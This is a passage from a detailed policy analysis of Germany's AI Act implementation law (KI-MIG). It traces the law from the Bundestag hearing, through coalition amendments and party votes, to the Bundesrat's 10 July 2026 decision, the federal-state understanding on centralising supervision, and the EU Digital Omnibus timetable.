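Neither coalition party answered the objection in the committee's report, and the Bundestag left § 4 unchanged. The government's earlier arguments about uniform interpretation and product experience explain why it preferred the Bundesnetzagentur to the data protection authorities, but they do not show that the chamber meets the directive's conditions.

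### Do the other authorities have to be fully independent too?

Botta saw a second, much larger risk in Article 70, which requires all market surveillance authorities to act independently and impartially. If that means complete independence, as it does in data protection law, almost the whole German system violates EU law. The KI-MIG gives no protection from instructions to the ordinary part of the Bundesnetzagentur or to the state authorities that inspect products.

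Legal scholars disagree about how independent the authorities must be. One argument for a lower standard is that Article 74(8) sets special conditions for the most sensitive systems, which would be pointless if every authority already had to meet them. Botta replied that this rule might only be meant to bring in data protection expertise. He also pointed out that EU law does not clearly distinguish "independence" from "complete independence". The treaties use "independence" for the European Central Bank and "complete independence" for the Court of Auditors, but lawyers understand the two terms in nearly the same way.

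The lower standard still seems more plausible. The conditions that Article 74(8) borrows are mostly about independence, not expertise, so they make most sense as an addition to the ordinary rule. Germany still faces some legal risk, though, because in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German law gave the Bundesnetzagentur too little independence from the government in regulating energy networks.

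Botta did not want to make every authority fully independent either. Voters elect a parliament, which controls the ministers, who control the administration. If hundreds of inspectors answered to no minister, this chain of control would break. He advised the government to have Article 70 clarified in the Digital Omnibus negotiations.

### What consumers, companies and civil society asked for

The consumer federation vzbv wanted lawmakers to pay more attention to the people AI systems affect. Blinn (2026), in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, noted that the cabinet had removed the September draft's requirement that the complaints system be easily accessible and user-friendly. The bill referred only to the technical rules on accessibility for disabled people, which do not ensure that a form is understandable.

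Blinn also asked for a permanent AI advisory board at the Bundesnetzagentur and drafted the clause. The board would have had 16 members, with eight from civil society, four from research and four from business associations. It would have met at least every three months, normally in public, and could have demanded information from the authorities. Blinn argued that the bill mostly let authorities decide when to seek outside advice, so they might never hear about problems they had not noticed. Botta and Sombetzki supported a similar board, modelled on the one that advises the Digital Services Coordinator. Pawelczyk wanted a council of business experts instead.

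Blinn also wanted the AI Act added to the list of consumer laws in Germany's Injunctions Act, to make clear that consumer associations could sue companies over violations. This would have given consumers another way to get the law enforced if the responsible authority was slow or short of staff.

Sombetzki and Botta called for a public register of the AI systems that federal authorities use. An EU database will list some high-risk systems, but they expected it to cover only a small share of the systems public offices use and to contain little useful information. The digital ministry already runs a "marketplace" where federal offices can present their AI projects, but participation is voluntary. Sombetzki proposed requiring every office to explain what problem a system is meant to solve, how it affects people's rights, how much energy it uses and who is responsible for it. Someone denied benefits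 could then check whether the office uses AI, which is otherwise hard to find out. The Netherlands already has such a national register.

Companies were more concerned about enforcement. Pawelczyk and Kilian objected to the rule that BaFin's orders take effect immediately, even if the company appeals. Kilian warned that a start-up with only one product could become insolvent before a court decides. They wanted to limit the rule to serious dangers. That would have been a reasonable compromise, since an authority could still have ordered immediate enforcement in urgent individual cases.

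Pawelczyk's request on remote testing is less convincing. He wanted authorities to agree on every remote test with the operator beforehand, because access to a running system could disrupt it or reveal unrelated data. Clear limits on the data and a secure connection would address these risks, but advance notice would give a dishonest operator time to make its system behave better during the test. He also asked for binding rules on confidentiality and security checks for the authorities' outside experts, which would place little burden on the authorities.

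On the regulatory sandbox, Kilian reported that companies sometimes stay away because they fear that taking part will attract the supervisor's attention. He suggested that the Bundesnetzagentur have a separate team run it and measure the team's success by how many companies complete the programme. Fetic wanted the sandbox to offer real or simulated test environments instead of only legal advice. The conference of data protection authorities had asked for a clause confirming that its members may open their own sandboxes. Botta thought they already could under the GDPR.

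The witnesses disagreed about whether public bodies should be exempt from fines. Botta considered the exemption unlawful, for the same reason as Braun and colleagues. Fetic welcomed it because the risk of a fine might discourage offices from trying useful AI, but she wanted it paired with intensive training and advice. Her argument would justify low fines or a warning first, but it is a weaker reason for having no fines at all, especially for an office that ignores repeated orders.

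Although consumer groups and industry usually disagree, Blinn, Sombetzki and Kilian agreed that the 43 posts planned for the Bundesnetzagentur were too few.

### What the coalition changed

On 10 June, eleven weeks after the hearing, the digital committee adopted a joint set of amendments from the two governing groups, the CDU/CSU and the SPD. The Bundestag's committee report explains each change. Some adapted the bill to the Digital Omnibus, which was almost finished by then. For example, the Omnibus moved machinery into the part of the AI Act that covers cars, so the coalition ensured that the machinery authorities could still get help from the coordination centre.

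The most important new clause is probably § 19, which requires the federal government to evaluate the supervisory structure twice and report to the Bundestag each time. The first evaluation is due within 18 months of the law taking effect, by late January 2028. It covers the authorities' experience with their tasks, how they work together and how the AI Act works in practice. The second is due within three years, by late July 2029, and covers the structure's effectiveness.

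The first evaluation is due less than two months after the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III begin to apply on 2 December 2027. It can therefore show whether the authorities exist, have staff and answer each other's questions, but little about whether they can supervise a recruitment tool or a credit scoring system. The second evaluation can draw on about 20 months of experience with these duties and is likely to be far more useful.

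For the second evaluation, the government must consider the views of companies, consumer organisations, civil society, employers and trade unions, as well as the authorities' views on their own funding, technology and staff. This gives critics of the low staffing a formal opportunity to repeat their case. The criteria include ease of use for companies and low bureaucracy, but not the protection of fundamental rights. § 19 does not require an independent evaluator, so the government will be judging a structure it designed itself.

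§ 20 creates a register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as systems that help control the supply of electricity or water. The AI Act requires countries to register these systems nationally instead of in the EU database, but the government's bill had left this out. Providers must register a system before they sell it or put it into service. Federal public bodies must also register before they use one. Private operators do not have to, so the register may not show which private companies use a system.

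The Bundesnetzagentur keeps the register and may pass entries to other supervisors and the Commission if they are needed for official tasks. The public has no access, presumably because a list of AI systems in power stations and waterworks would help attackers. Public bodies of the Länder are exempt from registration for constitutional reasons. A system developed by a city's water authority, for example, would not appear in the federal register, and the Länder would have to close that gap themselves.

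The coalition responded to the worry about inconsistent supervision by giving the coordination centre a more active role and adding a joint federal and state committee on AI. The SPD said the idea for the committee came from a practical test of the law with authorities and companies. The committee will belong to the German market surveillance forum, where authorities for many kinds of products already meet. Fetic had suggested a similar arrangement.

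However, neither the centre nor the committee can settle a disagreement between two authorities. The coalition also did not adopt Kilian's milder idea that an authority should have to explain why it departs from the common interpretation.

| Demand at the hearing | Result in June |
|---|---|
| User-friendly complaints system | In the text of § 8 |
| Clear responsibility for the right to an explanation | In the committee's reasons, but not in the statute |
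| Public list of the responsible authorities | In § 6 |
| Binding or formal procedure for disagreements | Joint committee with no power to decide |
| Permanent AI advisory board | Twice-yearly talks with the Bundestag's digital committee |
| Public register of AI in federal offices | No |
| Consumer associations' right to sue, in the Injunctions Act | No |
| Separate budget and qualifications for the chamber | No |
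| Limits on the immediate effect of BaFin's orders | No |

The coalition mostly accepted minor requests that didn't change the division of powers. One example is an online list of authorities, which helps companies but doesn't reduce the number of authorities.

In the resolution that the Bundestag passed with the law, the digital committee undertook to hold talks twice a year with people from public administration, business, civil society and research about how the AI Act is working. These talks give outsiders access to members of parliament, who can question ministers and change the law. But they offer much less than the advisory board that Blinn had drafted, because participants get no right to information from the authorities and no office or budget of their own.

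The resolution also supports the aim of a "one-stop shop", a single contact for companies, "within the federal order". The Bundestag accepted this goal, which the business witnesses shared, but did not specify how to reach it. Such resolutions put political pressure on the government but are not legally binding.

### How the parties voted

The digital committee took four separate votes on 10 June.

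| Parliamentary group | Amended bill | Coalition's amendments | Coalition's resolution | Greens' resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | For | For | For | Against |
| SPD | For | For | For | Against |
| AfD | Against | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Greens | Against | Abstained | Abstained | For |
| Die Linke | Abstained | For | Against | For |

The CDU/CSU praised the bill for using existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy. It argued that supervision and innovation are compatible, and cited the sandbox as proof. The SPD stressed the changes since March, above all the regular talks with civil society, the early evaluation and the indicators for the Bundesnetzagentur's advice.

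The AfD rejected the bill as a bloated new bureaucracy that would cost €49 million a year. It criticised the split between six federal authorities and 16 state ones, though Fetic's estimate of the number is higher. It also objected to the federal government's refusal to compensate the Länder for their extra costs. The business associations had a similar complaint about fragmentation, but they welcomed the law and wanted better coordination.

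The Greens voted against the bill for nearly the opposite reason. They thought supervision would be too weak, with too few resources, unclear responsibilities and no truly independent control. Their own 21-point resolution called for more staff, deadlines for handling complaints, an AI advisory board and a public register of AI in the federal administration, among other things. They also wanted to rule out face recognition in public spaces, live or on recordings. Sombetzki had also asked for a ban on such systems.

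In the independence dispute, the Greens wanted to turn the chamber into an independent office, following the rules for the Digital Services Coordinator, and to have the data protection authorities write binding guidelines on questions of data protection law. They did not ask to hand the supervision itself to those authorities. This was a sensible compromise, because it would have kept technical supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur while giving the final word on data protection to the authorities that know it best.

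Die Linke welcomed the new authorities as overdue but abstained because it believed the chamber could not be independent if it consisted of the same people who lead the Bundesnetzagentur. It voted for the coalition's amendments because they at least brought civil society into the evaluation. It also supported the Greens' resolution.

The smaller groups' votes varied by committee. Die Linke voted against the bill in the labour committee, and the Greens only abstained in the culture committee. These differences did not affect the result because the coalition had a majority in every committee.

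The Bundestag passed the law and the coalition's resolution the next day, 11 June, at its 83rd sitting. The official notice to the Bundesrat records the decision but not how each parliamentary group voted, so the previous day's committee votes are the clearest evidence of the parties' positions.

Bitkom (2026) welcomed the law that day as a pragmatic step, given how complicated responsibilities are in Germany. But it warned that Germany might end up with 16 different interpretations of the same EU law unless the Bundesnetzagentur could coordinate the Länder with binding procedures. The law then went to the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder.

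## The Bundesrat: from demands for central supervision to the decision of 10 July 2026

On 27 March 2026, a week after the Bundestag's first debate, the Bundesrat (2026) adopted an 18-point opinion on the bill. It supported the federal government's aim of applying the AI Act with as few extra national rules as possible, but objected to how much of the supervision the bill left to the Länder. The federal government replied on 1 April and rejected most of the requests.

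The Länder wanted to hand over a task to the federal government, which declined to take it. In German federalism, the federal government more often seeks a power that the Länder want to keep.

The Länder wanted central supervision partly because of money. Under Article 104a(1) of the Basic Law, the federation and the Länder each pay for their own tasks, so whoever supervises AI also pays the inspectors. A state that passed the work to the Bundesnetzagentur could hope to pass on the cost as well. The Länder also had practical reasons, some of them good.

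### Two requests with different legal problems

The Bundesrat's first request was to delete § 2(2), which leaves regulated products such as toys and medical devices to their existing supervisors, and to make the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for the AI in these products.

EU law would have allowed this. The product authorities are the default, but Article 74(3) of the AI Act lets a member state choose another authority in appropriate circumstances, provided that it coordinates with them. The German constitution was not much of an obstacle either, because most manufacturers are private companies. The dispute over products was therefore mainly about which arrangement would work better.

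The Bundesrat argued that the bill would create duplicate structures at federal and state level. It wrote that the principle of "one authority, one product" was mistaken in this case because the subject is complex and needs uniform enforcement.

The Bundesregierung still wanted to spare manufacturers a second supervisor. It answered that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the product that contains it, and that the affected industries had widely asked to keep the authorities they already knew.

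Both the Länder and the federal government said they wanted to avoid duplicate structures. The Länder meant that many offices should not each need their own AI experts, while the government meant that one manufacturer should not have to deal with several offices. The government had the better argument on products, because a state authority can ask the coordination centre for help with AI, whereas the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to learn about lifts, toys and scanners almost from the beginning.

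The second request concerned AI used by the Länder's own public bodies, such as police and universities. Under § 2(6), each Land chooses the authorities that supervise this use. The Bundesrat proposed a clause that would have let one or more Länder transfer this supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur or another federal authority by a treaty with the federation.

The Länder could support this request by citing the Federal Modernisation Agenda, a programme for simplifying public administration that the heads of the state governments and the chancellor had agreed on 4 December 2025. They wanted to bundle complex and technically demanding tasks, including the enforcement of EU regulations, and named the AI Act as a suitable case. Ten weeks later the cabinet adopted a bill under which every state would need its own AI authority.

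The Bundesregierung gave no real explanation for this change of direction. In one of its friendlier answers, it said it was examining the treaty proposal and looking for ways to implement the agenda.

### What the constitution allows

The government's main objection to federal supervision of Länder bodies was constitutional. It had "considerable" doubts about a federal authority checking the AI that these bodies provide or use, so it had left this work to the Länder.

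These doubts stem from the ban on mixed administration, which the Federal Constitutional Court derives from the Basic Law. Federal and state authorities must in principle carry out their tasks separately and on their own responsibility. Otherwise people could not tell who made a decision, and neither the Bundestag nor a state parliament could properly hold anyone to account for it.

The court has applied the rule to popular arrangements too. In 2007 it ruled against joint job centres in which the federal employment agency and local authorities together looked after the long-term unemployed. The Bundestag and Bundesrat later saved the job centres by amending the Basic Law. In March the Bundesrat called a similar amendment for AI supervision "conceivable", through an addition to the Basic Law's section on joint tasks. But an amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

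The ban also affected a more modest Bundesrat proposal that the coordination centre study a binding principle of "one checks for all", under which authorities would recognise each other's examinations. If one state's authority had already examined a learning program for schools, the other 15 would accept the result. The Bundesregierung rejected the study, arguing that the Bundesnetzagentur can advise a state authority but cannot decide for it, and that the centre should not evaluate a structure it belongs to.

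However, the government had not finished examining whether the Länder could adopt such a principle among themselves, and thought the answer depended mainly on their own law. An agreement between the Länder would avoid the problem of federal orders. It would also spare companies 16 examinations of the same product, though it would not give them a single national supervisor.

The government's constitutional argument was strongest against a federal law that imposes federal supervision on the Länder. It is less clear how far the argument applies when a state asks for that supervision. Consent removes the political objection, but the Federal Constitutional Court does not let the federation and the Länder rearrange their constitutional powers by agreement alone. A transfer of supervision must therefore either leave the state responsible or have a basis in the Basic Law.

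The Bundesrat also asked for § 2(6) to take effect a year later than the rest of the law, so that the Länder could choose authorities, hire staff and pass any laws they needed. The Bundesregierung pointed out that without § 2(6), the default rule in § 2(1) would apply, and the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise state bodies for that year. This temporary supervision would raise the same constitutional doubts as permanent supervision.

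That answer addressed the wording of the request but not the Länder's real need for time. The EU eventually gave them most of that time by postponing the high-risk duties for Annex III, which cover most of the sensitive AI in state offices.

### Scarce experts and diverging decisions

The Länder's first practical argument was the shortage of AI specialists, which the economics and justice ministries had cited in the first draft as a reason to concentrate supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur.

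The Bundesrat also expected the authorities to interpret the Act differently from one another, and its best example was tax software. The tax offices of the Länder share their programs through a network called KONSENS, in which one state develops a program and the others use it. Under the bill, up to 16 authorities could have reached different conclusions about the same program, even though taxpayers across Germany should get the same treatment.

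The Bundesrat therefore proposed that only the authority responsible for the state that develops such a program should assess it. The assessment would also apply in the other states, provided that those states did not change the functions that the AI Act regulates. The tax code already contains a similar rule for data protection. The proposal was sensible because it would have prevented 15 unnecessary examinations without involving the federation. The Bundesregierung said it was examining the idea.

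The Länder worried most about policing. The Bundesrat warned that if state authorities assessed the same police software differently, the police would face legal uncertainty, and that delays in coordinating the assessments could make it harder for them to keep the public safe. A federal authority has to examine the Federal Police's software anyway, and the Bundesrat thought the state forces could benefit from that work.

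The government conceded the danger, repeating the warning almost word for word. Its remedy was close coordination between the supervisors, the coordination centre and the security authorities, which may work, but only as long as they all want to agree.

Having several authorities examine the same police software may cause delays, but one of them may notice an error that the others missed. The Bundesrat did not discuss this advantage. A single supervisor would be faster and more consistent, but its mistakes would affect every police force in the country.

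### The cost estimate

The Länder also disputed the government's cost estimates. Besides the €33.1 million a year, the government expected them and the municipalities to have one-off costs of only €28,000, an average of €1,750 per state. The Bundesrat said this did not reflect reality, because new supervisors need staff, IT and more extensive record-keeping.

The government had surveyed the Länder in October 2025 and January 2026. The Bundesrat complained that the deadlines had been too short for valid estimates, and that nobody yet knew how the supervision would work in practice. It wanted separate figures for products, state bodies and media.

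In its reply, the Bundesregierung defended the estimate. It had surveyed Länder that account for 76.5 percent of all market surveillance at Länder level and extrapolated from them to the rest. It saw no concrete evidence that the result was wrong.

The percentage covers all market surveillance by the Länder, which is mostly product inspection. It therefore supports the estimate for AI in toys and machines, but it is weak evidence of what it costs to check police software or a university's admissions system. The October survey is even less useful for estimating those costs, because the draft at that time did not yet give the Länder the task of checking such systems. The Bundesrat, however, offered no figure of its own.

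The Bundesrat also wanted the federation to pay, on the principle that whoever causes a cost should bear it. The government answered that the AI Act, not the German law, created the duty to supervise. Since Article 83 of the Basic Law normally makes enforcing EU regulations a task of the Länder, they also have to pay for it. The KI-MIG only moves some areas from the Länder to federal authorities.

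This is legally convincing, and the Länder would struggle to win such a dispute in court. It is less satisfying politically, because the federal government had agreed in December to bundle the work, then left most of the cost with the Länder.

### Smaller requests

The rest of the opinion covered a wide range of subjects. The table shows some of the smaller requests.

| The Bundesrat's request in March | The government's reply in April |
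|---|---|
| The Bundesnetzagentur enforces all the AI Act's bans, including those on AI in products | No, because companies should have one authority for the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties |
| A wider role for BaFin, possibly covering all AI in banks | No, because BaFin would need expertise far outside finance |
| The Bundesnetzagentur authorises organisations that test AI in products for the first 12 months | No, because a temporary arrangement creates no legal certainty |
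| Inspectors may examine how tax software is built, but not taxpayers' data | No, because supervisors may need the data and have to justify every request |
| An explicit right for the Länder to run regulatory sandboxes | Unnecessary, because § 13 already allows it |
| The Bundesrat's consent to the digital ministry's regulation on sandboxes | No, because the regulation covers only the Bundesnetzagentur's own sandboxes |

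These requests do not follow a single plan. For products, the Bundesrat wanted one authority to supervise the technology, but for banks it preferred one authority to supervise the company. The chamber votes separately on the points of an opinion, which often come from different committees, so it can easily adopt inconsistent ones.

The Länder offered the federation the inspections but wanted to keep the sandboxes, which can attract companies and research to a region. This weakens the argument that only a central authority can find enough experts, because a state without enough staff to inspect AI would also struggle to supervise a sandbox.

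The Bundesrat had found a gap in the supervision of banks' AI. It asked who supervises AI that a bank uses for risk management or internal controls, which is neither clearly a financial service nor clearly separate from one. It noted that the AI Act's recitals mention risk management as a reason for involving financial supervisors. The government replied that the answer would be obvious in nearly all cases, but its examples, credit scoring and recruitment, were easy ones, and it did not say whether risk management counts as a financial service.

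The Bundesrat also pointed out that the bill provided no technical infrastructure for the sandbox. Companies would get legal guidance but not necessarily computers to train and test their systems on. This matters most for projects that reuse sensitive personal data, such as patient records, because developers need a secure place to process the data. The government referred to the funding it had already planned for the Bundesnetzagentur and told the Länder to pay for any sandboxes they open.

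### Doubts about the chamber that later disappeared

The opinion's most serious legal point concerned the AI market surveillance chamber. Four days after Botta told the Bundestag that the chamber violated EU law, the Bundesrat raised much the same concern. It asked the government to check whether the chamber could involve the data protection authorities and meet the EU's conditions for independence, so that Germany would avoid infringement proceedings.

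In a three-sentence reply, the Bundesregierung said that it had already examined the question thoroughly, that the chamber did not violate European law, and that the chamber fulfils Articles 41 to 44 of the directive because it acts completely independently. The government did not mention the separate budget or the rules on members' qualifications.

The Bundesrat's own position was not very consistent either. It doubted whether the chamber was lawful, yet its treaty clause would have let the Länder transfer supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur under § 2(5), the paragraph about the chamber, as well as under § 2(1). The Länder could then have given the chamber responsibility for their own police forces.

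Doubts about the independence of the AI market surveillance chamber then disappeared from the Bundesrat debate. When the Bundesrat's digital committee criticised the law in June, it described the chamber as independent and objected only that its remit was too narrow.

### The call for mediation on 26 June

After the Bundestag passed the law, the Committee for Digitalisation and State Modernisation was the only Bundesrat committee to deal with it. In the *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), dated 26 June, the committee recommended calling the mediation committee to seek a "fundamental overhaul" of the law.

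It rejected § 2(2) and § 2(6). Its reasons were mostly those from March: the shortage of specialists, unclear responsibilities, different interpretations, and the cost of building the same structures many times. It added that companies need legal certainty, and that fragmented supervision contradicts the EU's aim of harmonising the rules. It did not discuss the stronger coordination centre or the joint committee of federal and state authorities, which the Bundestag had added in the meantime, perhaps because it thought they changed too little.

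The committee's central claim was that the Bundesnetzagentur and its chamber would supervise only the use of AI "in the federal sphere", while the Länder would be responsible for a far larger area. This misdescribes the law, because under the default rule in § 2(1) the Bundesnetzagentur also supervises most AI in private companies, such as CV-screening software.

The Bundesrat had acknowledged this in its March opinion, where it described the Bundesnetzagentur, in the point about banks, as the responsible authority unless the law provides otherwise.

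The mistake probably comes from a sentence in the same opinion, in which the Bundesrat contrasted AI "in the federal sphere" with AI in the public bodies of the Länder and municipalities. If the sentence is only about the public sector, it is roughly correct, since the Bundesnetzagentur supervises federal offices and the Länder supervise their own. In June the committee reused the sentence but added § 2(2) to the Länder's side. That paragraph covers products from private manufacturers, so the comparison could no longer be about public bodies alone.

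The government estimates that about two-thirds of the yearly cost to public administration falls on the Länder and municipalities. This supports a weaker version of the committee's claim, that they carry the larger share of the work, at least measured in money. The committee could have said this without leaving out the private sector.

The committee wanted a full examination of every constitutional way to centralise supervision at federal level. Its examples were a treaty between the federation and the Länder, and extending the federal administration's powers in the law itself on the basis of Article 87(3) of the Basic Law.

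The Bundesnetzagentur's role under the KI-MIG already depends on Article 87(3), which could probably have supported central supervision of products as well. Central supervision of state bodies is harder to justify, because a power to set up an authority does not obviously include a power to inspect another government's police. The committee did not explain how Article 87(3) would overcome that objection.

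It also did not propose any new wording. A mediation committee usually works best when the disagreement is about particular clauses. Here the committee would have had to redesign the supervisory structure, and the law would almost certainly have missed the last session before the summer break. Because this was an objection law, the Länder could threaten little more than that delay.

### The decision of 10 July

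The law was the first item on the agenda of the Bundesrat's 1067th session. It was not on the "green list" of uncontroversial items, which the chamber passes in a single vote.

The Bundesrat's entire decision was "not to make" a request under Article 77(2) of the Basic Law, the provision for calling the mediation committee. Under Article 78, consent and the absence of a request for mediation are two separate ways for a law to come about. The KI-MIG came about in the second way, so it is imprecise to say that the Bundesrat "approved" it.

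According to the Hessische Landesvertretung's *Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Hessen und Ergebnisliste* (2026), the Bundesrat consented the same morning to a law on infrastructure and another on reducing bureaucracy in trade law. It let a packaging law pass without mediation but adopted a resolution with its own views. For the KI-MIG, the list records neither consent nor a resolution, so the formal result does not include the demands for central supervision from March and June.

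A resolution would not have been binding, but it would have put the Länder's expectations on record. They may have thought they no longer needed one, because they had reached an understanding with the federal government.

### How individual Länder voted

The motion for mediation needed 35 of the 69 votes. Records from five states show their positions.

| State | Votes | Position on mediation |
|---|---|---|
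| Hesse | 5 | Against |
| Berlin | 4 | Against |
| Mecklenburg-Vorpommern | 3 | Against |
| Hamburg | 3 | Abstained |
| Bremen | 3 | Abstained |

Land Berlin's *Ergebnisliste mit Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Berlin* (2026) records an explicit rejection of the committee's recommendation. The Hamburger Senat's *Abstimmverhalten des Landes Hamburg in der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026) records an abstention. Bremen's government left the choice to the state's representatives, who also abstained. The Senatskanzlei Bremen's *Beschlüsse der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026) gives their instruction as "free hand".

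None of the five supported mediation. But together they hold only 18 votes, so the motion could still have succeeded with 35 of the other 51. These records do not show how close the result was.

Party politics may explain part of the pattern. The CDU and SPD govern together in Hesse and Berlin, as they do at federal level, and had little reason to delay their federal coalition's law. The Greens, who had voted against the bill in the Bundestag's digital committee, share power in Hamburg and Bremen, so the coalition partners there may have disagreed. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern fits less well, because the SPD governs there with Die Linke, which had abstained on the bill.

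Differences in voting rules and priorities may explain why the full chamber declined the mediation that the committee had recommended. In a committee, each state has one vote, whatever its size, and a simple majority is enough. Specialists from the digital ministries also tend to judge a law by its content, while the state governments have to consider their relations with the federal government and the consequences of delay. The understanding gave the state governments another reason to let the law pass.

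### The understanding with the federal government

The federal government put a statement on the record at the session, according to the Landesregierung Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's *Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes M-V in der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026). Governments often use such statements to promise the Länder something that will not appear in the law. The statements carry political weight, but a court would not enforce them.

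The promise very likely concerned centralising supervision. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, published the same day by the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, describes an understanding between the federation and the Länder to concentrate AI market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur but keep the proven supervisory structures for particular sectors. In July they still had to conclude the administrative agreement that was to put this into practice.

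If that description is accurate, each side won roughly the points it had argued best. The product authorities and BaFin would keep their tasks, as the federal government wanted. The Länder would be able to hand over supervision of their own public bodies, as they had requested in March. The call to strike § 2(2) had failed.

The understanding did not change the law, so § 2(6) continues to apply to AI in state offices until an agreement takes effect. As of 10 July, Germany had therefore not bundled AI supervision for suppliers of school software, for example.

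An administrative agreement also differs from the treaty that the Bundesrat had proposed. A treaty between the federation and the Länder normally needs the approval of the state parliaments, which can easily take more than a year. Governments can conclude an administrative agreement among themselves, which is much faster. But such an agreement cannot override a statute, so some Länder may have to change their own law before they can name a federal agency as their supervisor.

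The constitutional doubts from April also remained. One known way around them is for a state to borrow a federal authority, which then legally acts as an authority of that state. The Bundesnetzagentur already oversees smaller energy network operators for several states in this way. The state remains responsible, so the two levels of government do not mix in the way the constitution forbids.

This model could work well for AI in schools or housing offices, but policing is harder. A state that borrows an authority normally keeps the right to give it instructions. For police systems, the state would have to give up that right, because the AI Act requires the authority supervising them to be completely independent.

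Bundling would also make the doubts about the chamber more important. If the chamber took over from the Länder, it could become responsible for AI in most of Germany's police forces and courts. A ruling that it lacks the required independence would then affect supervision across the country, not just at the federal level.

Money is likely to be the hardest part of the negotiations. When a state borrows an authority, it normally pays for the work. Paying would remove one of the Länder's main reasons for handing over the task, though sharing one team of experts should still be cheaper than employing 16 separate teams. If the federation paid instead, the Bundesnetzagentur's budget would have to grow considerably.

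### Reactions

The TÜV-Verband welcomed the Bundesrat's decision and the understanding, which it saw as the basis for applying the AI Act uniformly and efficiently. Its AI expert, Patrick Gilroy, said that Germany had to avoid differing assessment standards and duplicate structures. The association asked the federation and the Länder to conclude the agreement directly after the summer break. It also wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to have enough staff and technology to work effectively from the start.

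Its last demand was for Germany to set up efficient procedures quickly, both for market surveillance and for the notification of testing organisations.

The association has a commercial interest in this. Its members sell conformity assessments, but a notifying authority must authorise them before they can do the outside assessments that some AI systems need, so they lose business with every month of delay. They also benefit if the existing sector authorities stay in place, because many TÜV companies already work with these authorities on medical devices, lifts and other products.

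The demands may still be justified, because if too few organisations are authorised when the high-risk duties begin, manufacturers will have to wait for an assessment before they can sell their products. Small companies will probably wait longest. Fast notification is useful as long as the authorities still check whether each organisation is competent.

The point about staff is stronger than the association may have intended, because the government had planned the 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur for a law that leaves the supervision of state bodies to the Länder. An agreement that transfers this work without the staff to do it would make supervision nominally uniform but cause long delays.

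Bitkom had been more cautious a month earlier, when it called for binding coordination. Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, said the real test would be uniform enforcement in all 16 states and asked for common enforcement guidelines. An administrative agreement could meet much of this demand if every state joined. If only ten or twelve did, a company selling to public offices would still have to deal with several supervisors and would first have to find out which states had joined.

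The understanding offered much less to consumer and civil rights groups. Putting supervision in one agency meets none of their main demands from the March hearing, such as the advisory board and the public register. It could still help people who want to complain, because they would have fewer authorities to choose from and a better chance of reaching one with AI experts. But having the Bundesnetzagentur supervise the state police as well would hardly reassure anyone who doubts that its leadership can be independent of the government.

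## Building the supervision, from 29 July to December 2026

The KI-MIG is dated 22 July 2026, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). A German law normally carries the date on which the Federal President signs it. The federal law gazette published the KI-MIG on 28 July, and it took effect on 29 July. The next group of the AI Act's rules began to apply on 2 August.

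On 29 July the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was taking on a central role in applying the AI Act with immediate effect. In *Bundesnetzagentur*, an article for the technology site ComputerBase, Schäfer described the agency as the main market surveillance authority, the coordinator of the other authorities, the contact point for questions and the complaints office. The agency also took on the task of promoting AI innovation, but much of this work was still planned, including setting up a regulatory sandbox and expanding its AI service desk. Its president, Klaus Müller, called the AI Act a milestone and wanted the agency to be a point of contact for everyone who develops or uses AI.

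The agency had less to enforce than this list of tasks suggests, because the EU had postponed the largest group of duties two days earlier.

### The new timetable

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dates from 8 July 2026 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect unusually fast, on 27 July, because most high-risk duties were originally due to start less than a week later.

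EU lawmakers justified the postponement mainly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026, official German text). Germany was one of the late countries, so its delay helped to justify the extra time that its new supervisors now have.

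| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
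| At least one working regulatory sandbox per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

Some accounts did not yet reflect the changes when the KI-MIG took effect. Schäfer, for example, still gave 2 August 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties in sensitive areas.

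If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant start date, the high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. EU lawmakers explained that putting a single unit on the market before that date is enough to qualify for this exemption. A company that lawfully sells one copy of its CV-screening software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The bans apply to old and new systems alike.

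This gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027, and means the Bundesnetzagentur will probably start with few recruitment tools to check. How long that lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products constantly, and the agency may soon have to decide whether retraining a model on new data is enough to bring a tool under the rules.

Public authorities' older systems must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. A state police force that already uses face recognition could have slightly more than four years from the start of the KI-MIG before it must meet the high-risk requirements.

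### What the authorities could already enforce

In autumn 2026 the German authorities could enforce the original bans and the transparency duties. A company that runs a customer service chatbot, for instance, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. These duties are fairly simple to check, since an inspector can open the chatbot and see whether it has a notice.

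A third duty, which required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, became weaker. Since 27 July 2026, companies only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge, and do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An authority can still ask a company what it has done, but would struggle to show that a short online course was too little.

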